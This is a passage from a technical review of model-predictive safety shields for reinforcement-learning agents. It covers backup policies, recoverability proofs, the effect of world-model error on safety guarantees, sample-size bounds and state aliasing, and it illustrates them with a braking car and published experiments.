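1. It simulates one step of the task policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If this simulation reaches the invariant set without a violation on the way, the shield lets the task policy act.
4. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

A state that passes the test in steps 2 and 3 is recoverable. In symbols, let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows action $u$ in state $x$, and let $x_0, x_1, \dots$ be the states the backup policy passes through from $x_0$, so that $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_{\text{backup}}(x_i))$. Then $x_0$ is recoverable if

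$$\exists\, t < N: \quad x_0, \dots, x_t \in X_{\text{safe}} \;\text{ and }\; x_t \in X_{\text{inv}}.$$

This test is stricter than the one in bounded prescience shielding, which accepts an action if no violation occurs before the simulation ends. Here the car must also come to rest. If the simulation ends first, the shield treats the state as unrecoverable, so a horizon that is too short causes false alarms but no missed violations.

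The safety proof is an induction like the one for the exact shield. The agent starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. From any recoverable state, the next state is also recoverable. If the shield lets the task policy act, it has just checked this. If the backup policy acts, the agent moves one step along a path that leads safely into the invariant set, or stays in the set if it was already there. The agent therefore visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe. When the shield rejects an action, it doesn't have to search for an escape, because the test on an earlier step already found one.

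The backup policy rarely has to finish its manoeuvre. The task policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test, so a running robot may slow down for a few steps without stopping.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy drives the robot towards a resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering, and a second policy holds it there. Some resting points are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart, for example, falls at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a feedback controller to hold it up and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller should succeed. This computation proves that the controller will succeed only if the equations of motion are polynomials. The equations for the cart and pole are not, so Bastani uses a close polynomial approximation and loses the formal guarantee. The recovery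 policy needs no such computation and can be a neural network, because the shield simulates it again at every step. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, which reduces performance without making the robot less safe.

Bastani tested the shield on a cart that had to move to the right without its pole tilting more than 0.15 radians. The task policy had trained on 200-step episodes and was safe at that length even without a shield. In 1,000-step episodes, its measured safety fell to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set. In all these tests, the shield simulated the same equations that governed the cart.

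### What a wrong model does to the proof

The shield now simulates the braking car in a learned model that overestimates braking. Each braking step actually reduces the speed by 1, but the model predicts a reduction of 2. From speed 4, the model predicts speeds of 2 and 0 and a stop after 2 cells, whereas the real car travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. The task policy always proposes holding the current speed.

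| Road left at speed 4 | Road left after holding speed | Needed to stop, predicted | Needed to stop, real | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | Accepts, correctly |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Accepts, a missed violation |
| 2 | over the edge | – | – | Rejects, and the car brakes |

In the last row, the model predicts that braking will stop the car on the last cell, but the real car slows only to speed 3 and goes over the edge. The shield correctly rejected the action and handed control to the right backup policy, but it did so one step too late to prevent the fall.

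Both halves of the induction have failed. When the shield accepts an action, it has checked that the next state is recoverable in the model, but the model and reality have different sets of recoverable states. When the backup policy acts, the real car doesn't follow the simulated path, so we can't use the earlier test to predict where the car ends up.

The shield gets a fresh observation at every step, which corrects small errors while there is still room to react. A safety margin also helps, but its size is hard to choose. Four extra cells would be enough at speed 4. At speed 6, the model predicts a stop after 6 cells but the real car needs 15, so the margin would have to be 9. Underestimating the brakes is much less serious, because the shield then interrupts the task policy too often but the car stays on the road.

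### Allowing for random disturbances

Even with the right equations, wind or friction can push a robot off the simulated path. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) adds a random disturbance with a known distribution to each step. It defines a state as $\varepsilon$-robustly recoverable if, from that state, the backup policy stays safe and ends in the invariant set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

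The backup policy first plans a path to a resting point, then keeps correcting its course to stay near that path. A single simulation can't establish that this recovery is safe, so the shield simulates many recoveries with different disturbances. For each time step, it fits a box around the deviations from the planned path, and together the boxes form a tube. The state passes if the tube contains only safe states and its last box lies inside the invariant set.

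How many simulations does this take? For a state with $n$ variables, Li and Bastani derive that

$$N \ge \frac{n \log\frac{2eN}{n} + \log\frac{4}{\delta}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for a box to contain the next recovery's deviation with probability $1-\varepsilon$, except for a chance $\delta$ that the samples were misleading. With four variables and $\delta = 0.01$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 takes about 600,000 simulations by this formula. The experiments used 1,500, for which the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16 at each time step. Added up over a recovery of seven steps, that exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

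To save time, Li and Bastani also compute the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reuse them everywhere, and they estimate the invariant set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without them, the theorem shows only that a recoverable state is very likely to lead to another recoverable state. It doesn't cover an unlimited run, because a large disturbance can occur at any step.

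The measured results are much better than the theory suggests. On a cart-pole and two simulated vehicles among obstacles, the robust shield had no violations in 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. If those count as 150 independent runs, the results are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The original shield, which ignores disturbances, was only slightly safer than no shield, even though the disturbances changed velocities by at most 0.01 per step. This matters for anyone planning to use a learned model. Robustness reduced performance most for the vehicle that had to steer like a car, whose chance of reaching its goal fell by about 20%.

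Li and Bastani suggest that the disturbance term can also represent errors in the model. This works for errors that behave like noise and average out to zero, but the car's brakes are weaker than predicted on every step, so the errors add up.

### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Goodall's recovery-based shield learns the dynamics from the agent's experience. Its world model has one Gaussian process for each state variable. A Gaussian process predicts a bell curve instead of a single value, and the curve is wide where the model has little data. Ideally, a model with little data on the car braking at speed 4 would predict a wide range of stopping distances, including the true one, and the shield would reject the action.

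The shield uses a probabilistic version of recoverability. Starting from state $x_0$, the agent takes one action from the task policy and then follows the backup policy. The state is $\varepsilon$-recoverable if

$$\Pr\big(x_0, \dots, x_N \in X_{\text{safe}} \;\text{ and }\; x_t \in X_{\text{inv}} \text{ for some } t \le N\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

At time $t$, the shield lets the task policy act if the current state is $\varepsilon_t$-recoverable. The safety theorem assumes that the agent starts in the invariant set, that this set contains only safe states, and that the backup policy keeps the agent there. Under these assumptions, if the allowances $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, the agent avoids all violations during those steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof uses Bastani's induction and then adds up the risks. With an allowance of 0.0001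 per step, the theorem guarantees at least a 98% chance of avoiding violations over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000.

To check a state, the shield passes the bell curves through the model step by step, so that the uncertainty about one state feeds into the prediction of the next. This produces an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. Every ellipsoid must lie within the set of safe states, and the last one must also lie inside the invariant set. Using ellipsoids avoids sampling, which would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries per check to certify a risk of 0.0001 with 99% confidence. A 20-step check still took 1.7 seconds in a runtime test on the cart-pole.

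A second theorem connects the ellipsoids to real safety under three further assumptions. The true dynamics and the backup policy must respond smoothly to small changes. The Gaussian processes must be well calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true next state lies within a known multiple of the predicted spread. The distribution of future states must stay close to a bell curve. Calibration is the most important of these assumptions because it rules out the confident mistake about the brakes.

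Goodall tested the bell-curve assumption and found that it mostly held for the cart-pole. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the distribution failed the test for symmetry at each of the last nine steps of a 20-step recovery. With 5,000 samples the test detects even slight asymmetry, so the failure may not matter much, but a claim about one case in 10,000 depends on the tails of the curve, where small deviations matter. One step of the proof also doesn't look rigorous. It assumes that if each ellipsoid holds all but $\varepsilon_t$ of the probability, the entire recovery is safe with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$, but the risks at the separate steps could add up.

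By the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in all ten environments, with five runs in each. For four of these environments, the table compares the shielded agents with Bastani's shield and with constrained policy optimisation. Bastani's shield had the exact equations and an easier, noise-free version of each task. Constrained policy optimisation has no shield and limits average violations during training.

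| Environment | Return, Gaussian-process shield | Return, Bastani's shield | Return, no shield | Safety, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, rewarded for moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

Using a learned model instead of the true one seems to have worsened the results only slightly, but the experiments still relied on the true dynamics. Goodall derived the backup policies from the environments' equations, linearised around a resting point, and most of the invariant sets also came from known dynamics. The learned model therefore usually had to predict only whether the agent could return to a region already computed from the true equations.

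Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows the weakness of this arrangement. It earns 1 point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward. The invariant set around its standing position was so small that the shield judged nearly every state unrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot never hopped. It stood still for 1,000 steps, which earned 1,000 points and was perfectly safe by definition.

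### Recovering without giving up the task

Backup policies are often timid because their designers built them to reach a resting point and nothing else. A robot that brakes in front of an obstacle is safe, but it still has to get past. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure what this costs as recovery regret, the reward an agent loses by taking the backup policy's action instead of the best one:

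$$\mathrm{RR} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{backup}}(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*$ is what it can expect if it takes the backup action first and acts optimally afterwards. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{backup}}$ restricts the average to states where the shield intervenes.

Their dynamic shield uses Bastani's test to decide when to intervene, but then searches for a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible:

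$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n} \; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n) \quad \text{with every } s_i \text{ recoverable}$$

The last term is the task policy's estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon. The shield executes the first action of the plan and repeats the procedure at the next step. If the search finds no plan, the ordinary backup policy takes over, so the safety proof still holds. The training data also include a large penalty for each rejected action, which teaches the task policy to avoid triggering the shield.

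Banerjee and colleagues prove that with enough search, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^5$ is still 0.95, so the result guarantees little at the five-step horizon they used. The experiments are more persuasive. In eight environments with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened 76% less often than Bastani's. The hardest task was to reach a goal behind two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. For one type of vehicle, replacing Bastani's shield with the dynamic one cut interventions from 240 per episode to 24 and raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0. Bastani's shield kept pushing the vehicle back out of the first opening, so the task policy never learned how to act beyond it.

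These gains depend on a perfect deterministic model and on time to plan, about 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code. Planning also doesn't enlarge the set of recoverable states, because the ordinary backup policy must be able to recover from every state in the plan. It couldn't have helped on Hopper, where Goodall also ran the dynamic shield with the exact equations and it scored the same 1,000 points.

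### Who supplies the backup policy?

Engineers can write a backup policy when a safe resting point exists and they understand the machine well enough near it. The main advantage for a learned shield is that such a policy doesn't depend on the world model. A rule to brake stays the same when the model predicts braking incorrectly, although the shield may still apply it too late. The disadvantage is that the policy may work only in a limited range of states. Linear controllers work only close to the resting point, and Goodall describes finding large invariant sets for machines with legs and ground contact as an open problem.

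For agents that act on camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli argue that a backup policy must be learned in all but the simplest cases. Approximate model-based shielding trains this policy in the same world model that the shield uses for its rollouts, so an error in the model can affect both. Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 6 cells left and must brake at once. The model with overly strong brakes predicts a safe stop whether the car brakes now or holds its speed for another step. Training the policy to minimise predicted cost would therefore not favour braking now, and the shield's rollouts would not reveal the problem. A handwritten braking rule that took control at the same point would stop the car on the last cell.

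More basically, this version of the shield doesn't check whether the backup policy is any safer than the task policy. Its rollouts follow the task policy, so a predicted violation indicates only that the task policy is dangerous. No earlier test has established a safe way out, as it would have in Bastani's scheme. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the agent remains safe after a rejection provided the backup policy has converged. But convergence in a wrong model wouldn't be enough, and even a perfect policy can't save a car that is already too close to the edge. Their later shield, RECREG, follows the backup policy in its rollouts, so it does use the model to predict whether that policy would violate a constraint.

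In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) use a shield that simulates the proposed action and then searches for a way back to the previous state, instead of using a fixed backup policy. They assume that an agent can never leave an unsafe state, as when a robot has flipped over. So if a way back exists, the new state must be safe, and nobody has to specify what makes a state unsafe.

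A test in a simulated obstacle field compared the shield's verdicts with the truth over 300,000 random trajectories of 10 steps. The shield missed no violations. The number of false alarms depended on how closely the agent had to return to its previous state. With a tolerance of 0.075 there were 264,064, about 9% of all checks, and with 0.15 there were 27,974. The method suits robots that can turn round, but it would reject every move for the car on the cliff road, which can't drive backwards. After several rejections, the shield ends the episode and resets the environment, which is reasonable in training but rarely possible on a deployed machine. The method also relies on a deterministic simulator.

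### When two policies fight for control

Even with a safe backup policy, an agent can be useless if the task policy keeps steering it back toward danger. Goodall and Belardinelli found this problem when they moved from Atari to Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots drive to a series of goals and must avoid hazardous areas. The shortest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. The task policy steers the robot straight at the hazard until the shield intervenes and the backup policy brakes. Once the robot has slowed down, the task policy's next action passes the check and the robot heads for the hazard again, so neither policy ever steers it around.

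With the unmodified shield, returns varied widely between episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that this struggle is the cause, but they didn't test that directly, for example by counting how often control switched. To fix the problem, they give the task policy some information about safety during training. Normally, training makes an action more likely in proportion to the return $G_t$ that follows it. They compare three ways of changing this weighting.

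The simplest of the three methods adds a penalty critic, which estimates the same future cost $G_t^C$ as the shield's safety critics. The weight becomes $G_t - \alpha G_t^C$, so a high-reward route through a hazard gets less weight. The other two methods keep this penalty and also scale down the reward.

The first of these, adapted from a method called probabilistic logic shielding, multiplies $G_t$ by

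$$\frac{\Pr(\text{backup policy stays safe after } a_t)}{\Pr(\text{backup policy stays safe from the current state})}.$$

If an action leads to a state the backup policy can't recover from, the ratio is close to zero and the task policy gets almost no credit for any reward that follows. This comes close to training the task policy to stay in recoverable states.

Counter-example guided optimisation instead looks for simulated rollouts that contain violations and reduces the weight of their rewards. With the published settings, the rewards in a 15-step rollout with a single early violation keep about half their weight, compared with 72% for a rollout with none. The method therefore discourages a brief violation only mildly.

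Goodall and Belardinelli compared all three with an unshielded Dreamer agent that had an automatically adjusted penalty for violations. They trained each agent five times, for 1 million frames on the first and third tasks and 1.5 million on the second. The figures are averages.

| Task | Measure | Shield, penalty critic | Shield, probabilistic logic | Shield, counter-examples | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
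| Simple robot, hazards | Return | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| | Violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
| Simple robot, hazards and vases | Return | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| | Violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
| Two-wheeled car, hazards | Return | 8.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| | Violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |

The shielded agents committed roughly 40 to 60% fewer violations and earned less reward, especially on the two harder tasks. It isn't clear how much of the drop in violations comes from the shield, because the unshielded agent had a different penalty, which started out much weaker, and no agent used the new penalties without a shield. Even the best result was 9,354 violations in a million frames, or about one every 107 frames.

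The penalties also change the agent's objective, and part of the appeal of shielding was that it left the objective alone. If the system works well only when the task policy learns caution, some of its good behaviour depends on training again. In a longer run of 10 million frames on the first task, the agent with the simple penalty critic appeared to diverge, while the two more elaborate methods stayed stable. Goodall and Belardinelli don't yet know what convergence guarantees those methods have, if any.

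## How accurate must the world model be?

A learned shield's estimate of an action's safety can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error arises because the shield runs a limited number of rollouts, so the share of safe ones may differ by chance from the model's probability of a safe rollout. Running more rollouts in the same model reduces this error but not model error, which is the difference between the model's probability and the real one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove bounds on both errors for approximate model-based shielding, and these can be used to calculate how accurate a world model must be.

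### Sampling error

Suppose the shield could run its rollouts in the real environment. Each rollout would be like tossing a biased coin that comes up "safe" with an unknown probability $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits how far the observed fraction $\tilde\mu$ is likely to be from $\mu$ after $m$ rollouts:

$$\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

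Theorem 1 rearranges this. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With the published settings of $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and 512 rollouts, the failure probability $\delta$ is about 0.0005. The formula doesn't depend on the environment's complexity, so sampling error is easy to control.

### How one-step errors add up

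To measure model error, Goodall and Belardinelli use total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next state, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event $A$:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}|P(s) - Q(s)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If a car's brakes fail once in 100 uses and the model predicts that they never fail, the distance is 0.01. The distance does not depend on how far apart the predicted and real outcomes are. The model with overly strong brakes predicts a speed of 2 when the real car's speed is 3, so the distance is 1, the same as if it had predicted a speed of 50.

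The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, connects the error of one step to the error of many. Suppose the distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state, and run the real process and the model side by side from the same starting state. We can pair up their random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. While they agree, the same holds for the next step, so after $n$ steps they have followed identical paths with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$. The probability of a violation-free path can therefore differ between them by at most

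$$1-(1-\alpha)^n \le n\alpha.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the left-hand expression for the distribution of states after $n$ steps and uses a two-state example to show that the resulting bound on predicted reward can't be improved. The example also applies to shields. Suppose a safe state always leads back to itself in the model, but in reality it leads to a violation with probability 0.003 at each step. Every simulated rollout is safe, but the real agent has an 8.6% chance of committing a violation within 30 steps.

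Some accounts describe the error as growing quadratically with the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does so because it considers total reward, which adds up the errors from every step, and those errors grow over time. A shield only has to estimate the probability of a single event, so its error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

### The bound with the published settings

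Theorem 2 combines both kinds of error. If the one-step distance is at most $\varepsilon/n$ in every state, then

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

rollouts in the learned model are enough to estimate the real probability of safety to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is four times as many rollouts as in Theorem 1, because the proof reserves half of $\varepsilon$ for the model. For a look-ahead of 30 steps and a permitted violation probability of $\Delta = 0.1$, the published settings give:

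| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step error allowed in any state | $0.09 / 30$ | 0.003 |
| Safe rollouts needed to accept an action | $(1 - 0.1 + 0.09) \times 512$ | 507 |
| Confidence from 512 rollouts | $1 - 2e^{-512 \times 0.09^2 / 2}$ | about 75% |
| Rollouts needed for 99% confidence | $2\ln(200)/0.09^2$ | 1,309 |

An error of 0.003 is very small. The Atari emulator has a 25% chance of repeating an action, and a model that estimated this chance at 25.4% would be too inaccurate in any state where the repetition changes what happens next.

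Two details of the theorem need correcting. Its proof compares how often the real process and the model visit each state, averaged over the 30 steps, and derives a bound of $n\alpha/2$, or 0.045, on the difference in the probability of a safe path. The difference is 0.086 in the two-state example, so this derivation is wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 version of the theorem repairs the bound by halving the permitted one-step error to 0.0015. The 75% confidence is too low, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for probabilities close to 0 or 1. If 5 of 512 rollouts are unsafe, an exact binomial calculation gives 99% confidence that the model's violation probability is below 2.6%. That leaves 7.4 percentage points of the permitted 10% for model error, which corresponds to a one-step error of about 0.0026.

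Even with unlimited rollouts, all of them safe, the one-step error would still have to be 0.0035 or less, so extra computing power can't make up for a poor model. However this limit is calculated, the model can assign only about 3 in 1,000 of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step.

A longer horizon requires a more accurate model, but some hazards can't be avoided with a short one. In the crossroads environment of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk that comes later. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead did not change the final policy, which was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a 100-step horizon, no episodes were unsafe. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.09 over 100 steps would require a one-step error of at most 0.0009.

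### How much experience would that take?

Theorem 3 covers the simplest kind of learned model, a table that estimates each transition probability by counting. It guarantees a one-step error of at most $\alpha$ in a given state, with probability $1-\delta$, if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least

$$m \ge \frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states, although Goodall and Belardinelli note that the number of possible next states can take the place of $|S|$. With four next states, five actions, $\alpha = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem asks for roughly 15 million visits to every state-action pair. The Atari agents trained for 10 million steps in total.

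Much of this number comes from a crude proof, which bounds the error for each next state separately and adds the results. Four next states can form 14 groups that are neither empty nor complete, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group lowers the requirement to about 490,000 visits. But if an action has never caused a violation in 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its violation probability is below 0.003, so any method that learns about each pair separately needs at least that much data for each pair that could be dangerous.

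A neural network avoids this problem by generalising from similar situations. Without that, a world model could not work on camera images, because the same image hardly ever occurs twice. But Theorem 3 doesn't apply to neural networks, and Goodall and Belardinelli have no equivalent for them. For some simpler continuous systems, such as linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, their 2024 paper cites existing results on how much data is enough.

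A more promising approach is to design the shield to allow for the error that remains after estimating the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates an interval around each estimated transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with 95% confidence. The shield then assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals and permits only behaviour that is still safe enough. The safety theorem holds however wide the intervals are. Total variation appears only in the bound on lost reward, so a poorly estimated model makes the agent less effective but not less safe.

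The robust shields met their safety thresholds in tests on three small environments, each in two versions, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields built from the best single estimates often fell short at small and moderate sample sizes. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could exist. The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to reliably detect a violation rate of 1%.

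The guarantee also has conditions that are hard to meet outside small environments. The designer must supply a finite abstraction and a simulator that can sample every state-action pair in it. The designer must also know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because no amount of data can prove that an unseen transition is impossible.

### Average error and worst-case error

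Theorem 2 requires a small error in every state, whereas training minimises the average error over recorded data. Suppose a model is perfect on 99.9% of its training data and completely wrong on the remaining 0.1%, all recorded at the edge of a cliff. Its average error is 0.001, below the limit of 0.003, but its worst-case error is 1.

A small error everywhere is sufficient for the guarantee but not strictly necessary. The simulation lemma also has versions that use an average. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, averages over the states that the policy visits in the real environment, and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over those it visits in the learned model. For a shield, the second kind of average gives

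$$|\mu - \hat\mu| \le \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{model}}\big[D_{TV}\big(\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \hat{\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the real and simulated probabilities of staying safe, and $\mathcal{T}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ are the real and learned transitions under the task policy. An error in a state that no rollout reaches does no harm.

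This relaxes the requirement, but the average is over rollouts from the agent's current state, while the training loss averages over the whole dataset. As Jiang explains, a small average error on the data carries over to a policy only if the data cover the states that the policy visits. Suppose that 1% of the data come from the road near the cliff, where the one-step error is 0.05, and that the model is perfect elsewhere. The average training error is then 0.0005. But when the car is near the cliff, its whole rollout may stay there, and over 30 steps the predicted probability of safety could be wrong by as much as 0.79. Shields are especially prone to this problem because they keep the agent from gathering data near danger, where accurate predictions matter most.

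Could the training loss at least show whether the model is good enough? Dreamer's training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent state it predicts and the one it infers after seeing the next observation. Goodall and Belardinelli use Pinsker's inequality to convert this divergence into a total variation distance:

$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$$

For a distance of 0.0015, the divergence must be at most 0.0000045. DreamerV3, which the shields use, stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1, and a divergence of 1 guarantees only that the distance is below 0.71. The model may be far more accurate than that, but we can't confirm this from the loss. Even a perfect model of a random environment would have a positive divergence, because each new observation contains unpredictable information.

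### Is accuracy needed only where it matters?

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their assumption is strong, but reply that the model may need to be accurate only in safety-relevant states. Their argument is sound but limited. Total variation counts every difference between predicted and real states, including differences irrelevant to safety, such as a misplaced cloud in the background of a video game.

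It is hard to know in advance which states are relevant. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, can work backwards from the violations and list every state from which the agent could reach one within the horizon. Probabilities in other states don't affect the shield's decisions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes this kind of knowledge about transitions. But if the agent may slip in any direction, the list can include most of the environment's states.

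A designer who doesn't know where the critical points are has to estimate them from the model, so the estimates inherit the model's errors. For example, the model with overly strong brakes puts the critical point for a car at speed 4 at 2 cells from the edge instead of 6. A designer using it to decide where to collect more data would study braking at 2 cells, where the real car can no longer stop in time, and would see no need to check braking at 6.

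In the adaptive shield's experiments, which covered five environments, most of the reduction in average total variation distance between the learned and true models came with the first update. Later updates improved the estimates for frequently used transitions but hardly changed the average, so the average is a poor guide to how accurate the model is in the states the agent visits. The shield's developers also argue against aiming for a perfect model everywhere, since the agent would have to visit dangerous states to collect the data.

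But a cautious shield also blocks actions simply because it has little data about them, which can keep the agent from collecting more. In an aircraft task, this caution didn't reliably produce a safer policy. The agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield then rated that route safer than less explored alternatives and kept the agent on it. The developers therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield would allow it. This improves the model by giving it data on actions the shield would have blocked, but it also causes some violations.

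### What researchers measure in practice

Goodall and Belardinelli don't report the one-step total variation error of their Atari models, and they leave testing even the tabular theorem to future work. Researchers more often report the squared distance between predicted and actual states. *AnyGoal* (2026), for example, trains several world models on one dataset and compares their squared errors over 5 and 25 steps, on familiar tasks and on tasks with shifted goals. This comparison is a good way to find out whether a model gets worse on new tasks, but it doesn't show whether a shield could rely on the model, because each model's error is in its own units, such as pixels or latent numbers. *AnyGoal* also warns that a model that generates images can have a low error and still miss small changes critical to the task.

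Jiang gives a more basic reason for caution. A model that makes a single prediction and trains on squared error may not have a small total variation distance. Squared error is a reasonable substitute if the quantity of interest changes smoothly with the state, so that a slightly wrong state gives a slightly wrong answer. But safety often changes abruptly, as when a car on the last cell of road is safe but would be over the edge one cell further on.

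Errors in distance can also grow much faster than probabilities of error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the growth depends on how strongly the learned transition stretches or shrinks the gap between two nearby latent states. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a rollout of 30 steps, the total error stays below 0.1 if each step shrinks existing gaps by 10%. It can reach 0.3 if gaps keep their size, and 1.6 if each step stretches them by 10%. A shield for a robot that tends to return to a stable posture can therefore look much further ahead than one for a robot that is close to falling.

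Better mathematics won't relax these requirements by much. Lobel and Parr's bound is a big improvement when errors are large, but at $\alpha = 0.003$ and 30 steps it lowers the bound only from 0.09 to 0.086. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that progress has to come from changing the model's training objective. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise argues that the goal should be errors that stay bounded and calibrated over the planning horizon, rather than low one-step loss. It lists several techniques that help, such as ensembles and shorter rollouts, but finds that none eliminates the problem.

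### What an accepted action guarantees

If a world model meets the theorem's condition, then whenever the shield accepts an action, the agent has at least a 90% chance of avoiding violations for the next 30 steps, provided it keeps following its current task policy. This guarantee is much weaker over a long run. A run of 1,000 steps contains about 33 such periods, and if each carried the full 10% risk, the agent would have only a 3% chance of finishing without a violation. The theorem also doesn't cover the backup policy's actions, which the rollouts never tested.

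The proof also assumes that the shield can tell whether each simulated state is a violation. In practice a cost predictor classifies the states, and its errors are additional to $\varepsilon$. If the predictor fails to recognise a type of crash that was absent from its training data, all 512 rollouts can look safe even in a perfect world model. The safety critics, which stand in for the second half of the 30 steps, also introduce errors.

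A shield without a world model still has to estimate risk accurately. *ProSh* (2025) describes one that uses a learned critic to estimate the risk under its backup policy. The shield's formal guarantee covers only deterministic environments and depends on the critic's accuracy.

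## What if the model's internal state leaves out the hazard?

A robot's camera shows a pan on a hotplate. The pan may be cold or close to overheating, but the images look the same, so the encoder produces the same latent state. If the robot proposes to leave the pan on the heat for another minute, a shield that uses only the latent state has to give the same answer in both cases.

Suppose 10 of every 100 pans that look the same to the model are hot. If the shield accepts the action for all 100, it misses 10 violations, and if it rejects the action for all of them, it raises 90 false alarms. More rollouts don't help, because they all start from the same latent state. A better violation predictor doesn't help either, since even a perfect one could only assign every pan a 10% risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this problem state aliasing in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

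Memory sometimes supplies the missing information, as it does for the braking car's speed. A model that has seen a cold pan go onto the hotplate can estimate the pan's temperature from the time that has passed. But if the pan was already hot when it came into view, earlier images don't help.

### Accurate predictions that miss the hazard

A model can also leave a hazard out of its latent state when the hazard is visible in the images. An obstacle that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image takes up 0.1% of it, so omitting the obstacle barely increases the reconstruction error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object as examples of small details that matter for decisions.

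Some world models predict their own future latent states and never reconstruct images. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can minimize its training loss while its encoder discards every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. In the proof, the encoder keeps only stable variables that evolve independently of the unstable ones, so the model predicts them perfectly.

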